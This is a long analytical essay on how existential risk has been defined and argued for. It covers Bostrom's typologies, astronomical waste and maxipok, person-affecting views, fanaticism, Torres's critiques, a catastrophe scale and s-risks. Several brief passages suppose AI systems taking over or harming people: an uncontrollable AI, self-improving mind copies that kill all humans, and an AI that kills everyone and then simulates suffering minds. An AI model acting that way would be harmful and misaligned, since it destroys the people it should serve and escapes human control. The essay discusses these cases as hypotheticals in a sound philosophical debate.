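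Bostrom also argues that humans have inherited no biological or cultural ways of coping with such risks. Our fears and institutions come from dangers we have survived, so they may be poorly suited to one we have never seen. Stories could make this worse. Films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, because that would be dull to watch, so people may find it less believable than a war against robots that the heroes win. The argument is plausible, but Bostrom leaves most of it untested. He acknowledges that the evidence on how people misjudge risk is ambiguous and that findings about personal risks may not apply to existential ones.

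Another reason for a separate category is that reducing existential risk may take more reliable cooperation than, for example, protecting the ozone layer. Both are global public goods: they benefit every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has an incentive to leave the cost to others. But Bostrom observes that imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, while a single violation involving a robot that copies itself in the wild could be terminal.

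Bostrom concluded from this that if a country refused to control such a technology, and inaction would lead to existential catastrophe with high probability, other states would have a duty to intervene, by force if necessary. He thought they should use no more force than the task required, and that compensation might be appropriate. *Endgame Philosophy* compares this to the justifications governments give for pre-emptive war. A government could abuse the argument by exaggerating the probability, which outsiders would find hard to check. Bostrom's condition of high probability is therefore essential. Something can be an existential risk in his sense even if its probability is tiny, so calling it one is not enough to justify an attack.

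The last of his main reasons is that future generations also have a stake. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm by an amount that depends on how much we discount future benefits. With no discounting, all of Sagan's 500 trillion people count in full, but at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today, and most of those people would hardly matter.

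Bostrom added that the subject was neglected, and joked that scholars had written more about the dung fly. Research on existential risk as a single category was scarce, but plenty of people were studying some of the dangers in it. Bostrom acknowledged a vast literature on preventing nuclear war, and *Endgame Philosophy* reports a March 2020 database search that found only 100 papers on "human extinction" but 7,166 on "genocide".

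### Genocide and the "mere ripples"

*Endgame Philosophy*'s most serious charge against the paper is callousness. Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk and listed the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS among disasters that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter argues that this comes dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something called humanity survived it.

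Part of this criticism is unfair, because Bostrom wrote that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes from the next sentence but doesn't address that statement. Bostrom also put genocide in the terminal column, and "local" describes only how many people it affects, not how important their deaths are.

The remark about ripples is harder to defend. Bostrom justifies it by saying that these disasters haven't significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, and that they haven't determined the long-term fate of the species. The first claim is roughly true as a proportion. Even 100 million deaths, the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, is only about 0.1 per cent of everybody who has ever lived. But the victims' suffering was no smaller because so many other people had lived, and describing it by its share of the total invites the complaint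 he received.

Bostrom's claim about long-term fate is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. He counts the Second World War among the ripples, but a few lines later he dates the first man-made existential risk to a weapon the United States developed during that war. A disaster that humanity survives can leave it in much greater danger than before. The grid sorts outcomes and doesn't show such connections, so a reader could easily conclude that wars and genocides have little to do with existential risk.

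*Endgame Philosophy* goes further and argues that genocide meets Bostrom's definition, because those who commit it try to remake the human condition permanently and remove some ways of being human from the Earth. The loss is certainly permanent, but whether it drastically curtails the potential of humanity as a whole depends on what that potential consists of, which the definition doesn't specify. Somebody who thinks it consists largely in the variety of human peoples and cultures could reasonably conclude that genocide does curtail it drastically. But if genocide counts, the term no longer distinguishes disasters that leave humanity with an open future from those that don't, and we'd need another word for that distinction.

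The chapter also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse and forced relocation that others fear from climate change. Because some peoples have lived through the end of their world, this history undermines Bostrom's claim that nobody has developed cultural ways of coping with such an event. It doesn't refute his definition, since humanity as a whole kept its future. Researchers studying how societies survive collapse could learn from these peoples.

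*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a short reply to a similar attack, concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that newer accounts, especially Ord's, avoid them. That argument is more convincing for some criticisms than for others. Ord's definition doesn't depend on humanity becoming posthuman, but like Bostrom's, it ranks lost potential as worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers.

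That ranking can do harm because Bostrom used the grid to say where effort should go, as well as to sort risks. He warned against wasting moral effort on "feel-good projects", and wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk but would make little difference if spent on world peace. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. Saying that genocide is not acceptable doesn't answer somebody who objects to this priority, because the dispute is about which victims, present or future, should get help first.

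## 2003–2020: The argument for giving lost potential priority

Maxipok puts the losses of future people ahead of a great deal of present suffering, so it needs an argument that those losses are big enough. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that they are, based on the settlement of space, and in 2013 he added a calculation for a humanity that never leaves Earth. Ord defended a similar priority in *The Precipice* (2020) but relied much less on the arithmetic, which had always bothered him.

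### Speed or safety

Most of the energy that stars give off goes unused, but an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. For a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of well-being, each year without such a civilisation is therefore a loss of all the lives it would have contained. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If ten billion people could live around each of its roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost with every second of delay. He estimated that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if minds could run on computers.

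He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though his argument sounds like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could probably hasten or delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. If a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that we never settle space. A ten-year delay would then be worth accepting if it cut the risk by just a millionth of a percentage point. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

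The title's meaning has since shifted towards this conclusion. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, people who cite the idea in arguments about the long-term future typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than the loss from delay.

### The premises

The full argument, combining the two papers, runs roughly as follows:

1. A future life matters as much as a present life of the same length and quality, whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet.
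2. The value of lives adds up, so two such lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. The future could contain vastly more good lives than the present does.
4. An existential catastrophe would prevent almost all of those lives, or destroy almost all of their value.
5. What we do now can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
6. We should compare ways of helping humanity by their expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

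If all of this is right, reducing existential risk even slightly is worth more than almost anything else we could do for humanity.

The opening premise makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the date of a life doesn't matter, and Ord defends this well. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an older brother's life would matter more than his younger brother's, even if both were equally long and happy. An event 10,000 years from now would matter about 20,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years from now. Hardly anybody believes this. But both brothers exist, so the example doesn't support the second claim, that a life which never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. Someone can believe that a child born in a hundred years matters as much as a child today and still think that nobody loses anything if the child is never born.

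The premise about adding up requires only that a significant part of what we value grows in step with the population. Bostrom allows that other parts, such as diversity, may not. He also thinks the argument can still hold if we discount the future, but only at a rate far below 1 per cent a year.

The argument also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think typical lives already are, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. A rich civilisation might choose not to, but on his definition a future full of people victimised by the rich would be an existential catastrophe, so the assumption applies only to futures that avoid one.

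Ord thinks it's fair to ask why we should help people in the distant future, since they'll probably be richer and more capable than we are and might be expected to look after themselves. He regards existential risk as the best answer. Later generations can repair most of the damage we leave them, but they can't undo their own non-existence or escape a permanent trap. They also can't pay us to be careful. Bostrom remarks that the quadrillions of people who might live if we avoid catastrophe would gladly pay astronomical sums for slightly more effort on our part, if they could.

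### A millionth of a percentage point

The 2013 paper's modest calculation leaves out space travel and digital minds. Like Parfit, Bostrom assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore has an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

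His larger example assumes that computers spread across the reachable universe could run at least 10⁵⁴ years of human experience, or 10⁵² ordinary lifetimes. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considers a much smaller cut in risk, of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

| | People on Earth | Minds on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
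| Chance that the estimate is correct | not discounted | 1 per cent (10⁻²) |
| Cut in existential risk | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Expected lives, multiplying the inputs | 10⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Expected lives, as Bostrom gives them | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ |

The last two figures for computer minds don't match. Bostrom writes that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰. His figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, so correcting it strengthens his conclusion. Still, it's a little worrying that an error of this size makes no practical difference. One input is so large that the others could be badly wrong without the answer looking odd.

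The modest calculation is easier to check, but 10¹⁶ is the number of people who *could* live, and avoiding catastrophe this century wouldn't guarantee that they would. If humanity had a one in a thousand chance of lasting the full billion years, and would otherwise die out fairly soon, the expected loss would be nearer 10¹³ lives. Later critics pointed out that a risk that persists in every later century could reduce it much further. Bostrom can reply that he has left out space, where the possible numbers are far larger, but the argument would then depend on the speculative estimates again.

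He also concludes that saving a billion lives would have side effects on existential risk, for better or worse, that would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. On the modest figures, the side effects outweigh the rescue if they change the risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. We would then have to judge such a rescue mainly by consequences that nobody could measure. This may follow from the premises, but many people would take it as a reason to doubt one of them.

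### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue for maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule covers only what people do out of concern for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't require parents to neglect their children for the sake of the far future.

Maxipok is easily confused with maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom says maximin implies that we should all start partying "as if there were no tomorrow". Suppose a government can fund either an asteroid defence that would halve a one in a thousand chance of extinction, or a year of public festivals. Extinction is the worst case either way, because no government can remove every risk. Under maximin, the government should fund the festivals, because people would enjoy themselves more before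 extinction, while under maxipok it should fund the defence.

Maxipok does not favour standing still either, because Bostrom counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel and stay up longer by hovering, but it would eventually fall. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. The comparison is helpful if our present condition is unsustainable, but someone who thinks people could live well for thousands of years with something like today's technology won't accept that premise.

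The rule also ignores differences between OK outcomes, which could be large. For example, one policy might carry a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and another an 11 per cent risk. If catastrophe is worth 0, and an OK future is worth 1 under the safer policy and 2 under the riskier one, their expected values are 0.90 and 1.78, but maxipok still chooses the safer policy. Bostrom needs to assume that we can't do much to influence how good an OK future is, or that this influence is small compared with our influence on risk. He did say that maxipok was at best a rule of thumb and that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* later challenged the rule's exclusive focus.

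### Ord's other reasons

Ord came to the subject from work on global poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society for people who pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and was reluctant to turn to the long-term future because it felt so much more abstract than present suffering. In *The Precipice* he bases the case for preventing existential catastrophe on the future, but also on the present, the past, humanity's character and its place in the universe. He says a reader needs to accept only one of these reasons to care about prevention. Not all of them hold, however, if we give no weight to lives that haven't begun.

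The appeal to the present concerns the people alive when an existential catastrophe happens. In almost any realistic case, they would die early or see everything they cared about collapse. They have as strong a claim to protection as the victims of any other disaster.

In his appeal to the past, Ord argues that each generation learned from the ones before it and passed on a little more, and that without this inheritance we couldn't make even a crude iron shovel. He borrows the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. An existential catastrophe would make us the first of some 10,000 generations to break it. Since we can't give anything back to the dead, Ord argues, we should pass on what they gave us.

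Ord allows for two ways of understanding this duty. We might owe it to the dead, much as a promise to a dying friend still binds us afterwards, and then it doesn't matter whether the unborn have any claims. Or we might owe it to future generations because of what past ones did for us, which makes little sense if nobody in the future can have a claim on us. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, avoids this problem because he thinks we owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and the hope of a more just society. That loyalty belongs to people who are alive, as did the "common world" that Schell feared losing.

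Ord's appeal to character treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. Humanity is about a fifth of the way through the million years a typical species lasts, and he compares it to a teenager who is strong enough to do serious damage but rarely thinks past the next few hours. *The Precipice* opens with a case of this recklessness. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American warships tried to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface by dropping small explosive charges, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, who thought war might already have started, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines sent with it, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused to give his consent.

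Leaving so much to chance was imprudent even if we consider only the people alive in 1962, though it may not have put the species at risk. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war. It is harder to say whether neglecting the distant future is imprudent. Prudence means looking after one's own interests, so this neglect is imprudent only if humanity's interests include those of people not yet born.

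It's also unclear that humanity can have a character. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that in principle a civilisation can. On some accounts, a group has a virtue if it is disposed to behave in the right way. Others require its members to commit themselves jointly to a goal because it is good. A market would fail this stricter test, because it may make everybody richer without anyone in it aiming at that. Humanity today seems closer to a market than to a group with a joint commitment, and Sandberg accepts that people can dispute whether it has enough coordination to count as one civilisation. Ord's fallback is to treat talk of civilisational vices as a way to diagnose our weaknesses. That is sensible, but it helps only people who already have some other reason to want humanity to survive.

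His last reason is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. If so, our extinction would remove the only beings who can understand the universe or act for moral reasons. This argument doesn't rely on the well-being of future people, so it can hold even if their lives don't count morally. It fails on a strict person-affecting view, however, because an empty universe is bad for nobody. It also depends on whether we are alone, which nobody knows.

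Bostrom also has an argument for people who aren't sure what is valuable. Our ideas about ethics may be confused, and a wiser humanity might recognise goods that we can't yet imagine. Avoiding existential catastrophe keeps that possibility open. The argument requires very little agreement about values, but some confidence that later generations will use their options well. Bostrom includes this condition himself, saying that we want a future humanity with great powers "and a propensity to use them wisely".

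The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* entry distinguishes reasons to reduce existential risk from reasons to prioritize it, and notes that people often conflate the two. Reducing existential risk may be harder than, say, improving the lives of farmed animals, but a longtermist can still put it first because so much more is at stake. Duties to the dead and loyalty to a shared project are hard to quantify, so it's difficult to say how much present suffering they outweigh. Ord's wider set of reasons gives more people reason to care about existential risk, but the claim that it should come before nearly everything else still depends mostly on the value of the future.

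### If only the living count

If a person-affecting view is right, existential catastrophe is bad only for the people alive when it happens. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that, on this view, the harm of sudden extinction would be the loss of an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He thought this was similar in scale to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically take priority over everything else.

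Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives if future people count, but only 80 if we count just the eight billion or so people alive today. Leaving out future people therefore reduces the value by a factor of more than a million, and cuts in risk that small are then not worth much effort.

Cutting the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, about as many people as die from all causes in fifteen months. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore still support a government programme that could achieve this at reasonable cost, and should compare it with vaccines or clean water in the usual way. But some existential risks would matter much less to them than others. They would hardly care about a slow decline in fertility that ended the species, apart from its effects on people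 alive now, or about a tyranny that took power two centuries from now.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that the strict person-affecting view also has strange consequences. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. If we use up the world's resources, people in 2300 may live much worse lives as a result, but most of them wouldn't have existed had we been more careful. As long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made them worse off, and on this view we have done them no wrong. Most people find that hard to accept. This suggests that we must give future lives some weight, though it doesn't prove that we must give full weight to every possible life.

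A different reply accepts the view but argues that people now alive have more to lose. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1 per cent chance to some of them surviving until humans settle space. If medicine could extend their lives enormously, they would each lose much more than 40 years in an existential catastrophe. But this makes faster technological progress valuable as well as safety, because people who die of old age before these advances arrive also miss out.

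More than twenty years later, he showed how far this can go. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability, if we consider only people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching it immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

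(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. The choice between now and never is also artificial, and in his more complicated models people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. In many of those models, the best course is to move quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The best delay is longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives, and he notes that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

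In 2003, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth more than ten million years of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives drastically different advice about waiting, mainly because it doesn't count future generations. Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind about whether they should count. He writes that existential risk becomes a central concern once they do, and leaves that analysis for later work. When he introduced the online version, he also warned that the paper leaves out other important factors. These caveats didn't satisfy Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

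So a person-affecting view reduces the priority of existential risk, and it may also justify taking a risk that maxipok rules out, if a dangerous technology could lengthen the lives of people now alive. This does not apply to nuclear war or an engineered plague, which would not benefit people now alive.

Someone who only leans towards a person-affecting view might allow for being wrong by giving a one in a thousand chance to the view that every future life counts in full. The expected loss on the modest figures is then still 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population. Bostrom thinks we should take moral uncertainty into account but calls exactly how to do so an open question. Multiplying like this isn't obviously the right way, because it lets a theory we think is almost certainly false dominate our decisions simply by implying that more is at stake.

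### Tiny chances of enormous value

The same worry applies to the main argument. Suppose we can either save a billion people for certain or cut existential risk by 10⁻²⁰. With the inputs of Bostrom's larger example, the cut in risk is worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation, so the argument implies that we should choose it. But it has only a one in a hundred billion billion chance of making any difference. Somebody who always chose this way could let a billion people die again and again and would almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers often call this problem fanaticism.

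Ord compares the argument to a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the faulty step but remain fairly sure there is one. In his experience, the argument convinces only a few people, and some from the humanities are alarmed that anyone would base moral decisions on it. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues for theories of this kind, but he sets them aside.

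The argument is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a particular donation or policy lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount. A safety project might prevent an accident or spread dangerous knowledge. When the effects are this small, the case for an action depends on a guess about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

The most natural reply is that the real risks aren't tiny. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. Bostrom reported in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Bostrom cites an informal poll of mainly academic experts, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. He also cites a British government review of climate economics that used a 0.1 per cent chance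 of extinction each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. That figure was an input for calculating how much to discount the future, so it isn't independent evidence of the danger. Still, even a tenth of Ord's estimate would be far larger than the chances we take seriously when we buy fire insurance.

But a large risk isn't necessarily one that anyone can reduce by much. One donor might change a one in six risk by only one part in a hundred million, so the argument would again depend on very small probabilities. Small contributions can add up, though. If 10,000 researchers and officials together cut the risk by one percentage point, each contributes one in a million on average. We don't usually consider people fanatical for voting, even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

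This also shows why ignoring small chances won't work. Suppose we disregard any probability below one in a million. A company could then carry out 10,000 experiments, each with a one in two million chance of killing everyone, and we would object to none of them, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent. A sensible cut-off would have to apply to whole programmes rather than single acts, and even then the choice of cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

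For someone who counts future lives, the case remains strong without astronomical numbers. If the population holds steady at eight billion and people live about a hundred years, 80 billion people will live over the next thousand years. A programme that cut the risk of losing them all by a tenth of a percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. We could weigh it against other large public projects without assuming that people will settle distant galaxies or relying on one in a billion billion chances. Anyone who finds fanaticism unacceptable can still accept this argument, but they have to give up Bostrom's suggestion that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

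## 2008–2023: Where global catastrophe ends and existential catastrophe begins

Bostrom's 2002 definition doesn't say how many people a disaster has to harm before it is global, or how much potential humanity has to lose before the loss is existential. Later authors tried to set both thresholds. A threshold for deaths was easier to set because people can count deaths soon after a disaster, but it may take centuries to find out whether a loss of potential is permanent.

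### How many deaths make a catastrophe global?

In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Ćirković defined a global catastrophe loosely and added two reference points, which the EA Forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not be a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would be one, even if some region escaped unharmed. The editors left the thousandfold range between these figures vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum's review treats the upper figures, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, as the book's definition.

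Either figure is enough, so a financial crisis that cost $10 trillion would qualify even if hardly anyone died. A fixed sum also becomes easier to reach as the world economy grows. Whether Covid-19 qualifies by deaths depends on which count we use. By early 2022 it had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths, which falls in the vague range, but the true toll was probably above 20 million.

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) sets the threshold at a billion deaths, or about a tenth of the world's population, which is a hundred times the 2008 figure. The number comes from the Global Challenges Foundation. The 1918 influenza easily passes the 2008 threshold but falls short of this one even on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, about one person in eighteen at the time. Laws and forecasting studies have since used other numbers.

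A death toll cannot separate global from existential catastrophes, however, because some existential catastrophes might kill nobody. *The Precipice* describes "desired dystopias", which are bad and permanent futures that many people at the time want. For example, everyone might adopt a single fundamentalist religion that no later generation can leave, or people might replace humanity with machines that turn out to feel nothing. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that such a change might involve no sudden rise in deaths and no economic damage. It could therefore be an existential catastrophe without being a global one by the 2008 figures.

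This seems to conflict with a chart in the 2008 book that shows existential risks as the worst of the global catastrophic risks. One way to resolve this is to rely on the book's general wording, "serious damage to human well-being", and treat the figures only as illustrations. A permanent loss of most of humanity's future is serious damage on almost any view, even if the people living through it don't notice.

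### The 2013 grid

That chart enlarged Bostrom's original six boxes by adding a "trans-generational" scope and an "imperceptible" severity. In 2013 he enlarged it again, adding a "pan-generational" scope for permanent harms, so "trans-generational" now meant only that a harm lasts for many generations. He also renamed the highest severity from "terminal" to "crushing", since "crushing" better describes something people may live through. The resulting grid has five scopes and three severities, and existential risks fill only the box that is both pan-generational and crushing.

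The extra scope separates long disasters from permanent ones. If a brutal world government ruled for 200 years and then fell, it would ruin the lives of many generations, but humanity could still have nearly all of its future. On the 2013 grid, this is a trans-generational harm, one step below an existential one.

Bostrom also replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes. They depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the point where its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable.

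| Class | Reaches technological maturity? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out early |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives, but never recovers from a collapse, keeps collapsing, or stops progressing far below maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Yes | Humanity gets the technology but uses it to build something of little value, or something good that can't last |
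| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Humanity makes a good start with its mature technology, then permanently ruins its prospects |

The classes follow the order in which humanity could fail, so they leave fewer gaps than the older ones, but they also have some odd results. If a civilisation that had settled a thousand star systems destroyed itself in a war, its end would count as subsequent ruination and not "human extinction", though nobody would be left alive. A contented world that stopped a little above today's technology would still count as permanent stagnation, so anyone who rejected Bostrom's earlier idea of "technological arrest" will reject this class too.

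The grid and the classes clarify what kinds of loss Bostrom had in mind, but not how large a loss has to be to count as existential. A flawed future could be anything from slightly disappointing to worthless, and somebody has to choose a threshold within that range.

### Torres: scope mixes space with time

Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, criticised the 2008 grid in two short essays in early 2015. Torres's main objection was that the grid's scope axis mixes how many people a harm affects at one time ("personal", "local" and "global") with how long the harm lasts ("trans-generational").

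In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) imagines a survivable mutation that passes from parent to child indefinitely. It may affect only one person at a time, so it is personal, but it is also trans-generational, and the grid allows only one of these labels. Ageing fits badly for a different reason. It kills people all over the world, so it seems to be both global and terminal, but humanity doesn't grow old and die, because new people replace the old. Bostrom and Ćirković put ageing on their chart with a question mark.

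Torres's solution is to ask three separate questions:

- Does the harm affect one person, one region or the whole world?
- Does it last for a generation or a few, or for good?
- Can its victims survive it?

Ageing is then global and terminal but limited to one generation at a time. The mutation is personal, endurable and permanent. The volcanic winter after the eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, was global, endurable and short, lasting six to ten years.

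Torres is right about the axis. Bostrom could reply that scope means the total number of people affected, but then a mutation that harms fifty descendants one after another would have the same scope as an accident that harms fifty people at once. That definition would omit information that matters for other purposes, such as how much time we have to find a cure. The objection matters less at the top of the grid, because an existential catastrophe affects everyone and is permanent.

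Torres's new typology also lacks a clear threshold for existential risk. It counts every global and permanent harm that nobody survives as existential, but it counts those that people survive only if they are especially bad. A permanent loss of one per cent of human well-being and a permanent global slave state would share a category, and we would still need to decide which of them is bad enough to be existential.

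The other essay, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), is about who has to survive. In its example, scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and the copies make themselves far more intelligent than any human, kill us all, then settle the galaxy and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so on Bostrom's wording this is not an existential catastrophe, even though every human is dead. Defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction would fix this case, but it would wrongly count our peaceful evolution into a wiser species as an existential catastrophe.

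Torres tentatively suggests defining an existential catastrophe as one that befalls the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the right answer in both cases, but it makes the category depend on who "we" are. Someone who cared about the happy copies as much as about ordinary people might see the massacre as a terrible crime and still deny that the future was lost.

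Torres also thinks "permanent" may be too strong. A disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years wouldn't count as existential if humanity then recovered, and hardly anybody who uses the term would want that result.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's scale

Turchin and Denkenberger avoid most of these disputes by using human extinction as their reference point. They argue that lost potential is unmeasurable, since one could even describe ageing as a huge loss of potential, whereas it is fairly clear what it means for everyone to be dead. They then rank other catastrophes by whether they are smaller or larger than extinction. Their scale has five sizes:

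1. a global catastrophe, which kills more than a billion people
2. the collapse of civilisation, which only a small group survives
3. human extinction
4. the end of all life on Earth, after which no other species could build a civilisation here
5. the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe, for instance by a physics experiment that made space itself unstable

They combine size with probability to give each danger one of six colours, in imitation of the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worrying an asteroid is. For human extinction in the next hundred years, the colours work like this:

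| Colour | Probability | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major public investment |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Artificial intelligence that nobody can control | Rationing and strict regulation |
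| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to begin | An economy on an extreme war footing |

Turchin and Denkenberger made the bands wide because they think that a precise figure for most of these risks would be meaningless, and that we would do much the same about a 5 per cent chance of an asteroid impact as about a 25 per cent chance. They also let experts raise or lower a risk's colour for other reasons, such as urgency. This makes the scale flexible but the colours hard to interpret. The table above puts uncontrollable AI at 10 per cent or more, while their chart of sizes puts it at 1 to 10 per cent, under the end of all life on Earth, so a reader who sees only "red" can't tell which estimate it is based on.

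The scale's most useful idea is that smaller catastrophes can lead to larger ones. After a collapse, for example, a new disease might stop the survivors from living close together. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that a collapse has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, and that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation at very roughly 10 per cent this century, so the existential risk from such a war would be about 1 per cent.

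These are guesses, and the one for global catastrophes looks high. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors. Their own minimum estimate is 100 to 1,000 times larger. Oman was considering only one disaster, while they include everything that might follow from it, such as another war or a pandemic among weakened survivors. That could explain some of the gap, but they give no calculation showing that it explains a factor of 100.

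### Where s-risks fit

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Bostrom left room for something like this in 2013, noting in brackets on his grid that scope could extend to "cosmic" and severity to "hellish". Turchin and Denkenberger add s-risks to their diagram of catastrophes but mostly leave them out of the scale.

The usual definition of an s-risk used to require more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that specialises in s-risks, later changed this to a significant amount relative to expected future suffering. Lukas Gloor, who had worked there, explains why in a comment on the *Venn diagrams* post. In a civilisation that filled a galaxy, even occasional headaches could add up to more suffering than all of Earth's history, and people found it off-putting to call an otherwise wonderful future an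 s-risk.

Many s-risks are also existential risks. A world government that kept billions of people in slavery for thousands of generations would cause suffering on a huge scale and destroy most of humanity's potential. A society that ran vast numbers of conscious computer programs without realising they were in pain might do the same. An AI could cause both extinction and an s-risk by killing everyone and then running detailed simulations of suffering minds for its own purposes.

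But an s-risk doesn't have to be existential. People who agree on every fact about a future could still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they weigh suffering and happiness differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example is a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity achieving its full potential. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering would call it an existential catastrophe, and might say the same of any future unless suffering is almost entirely gone.

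An s-risk might also fail to be existential because the suffering ends. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. They outnumber everyone we expect to live after 2200. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life goes back to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but humanity keeps its future. Greaves suggests that we might require permanence to exclude such cases, mainly because no realistic danger looks like this one.

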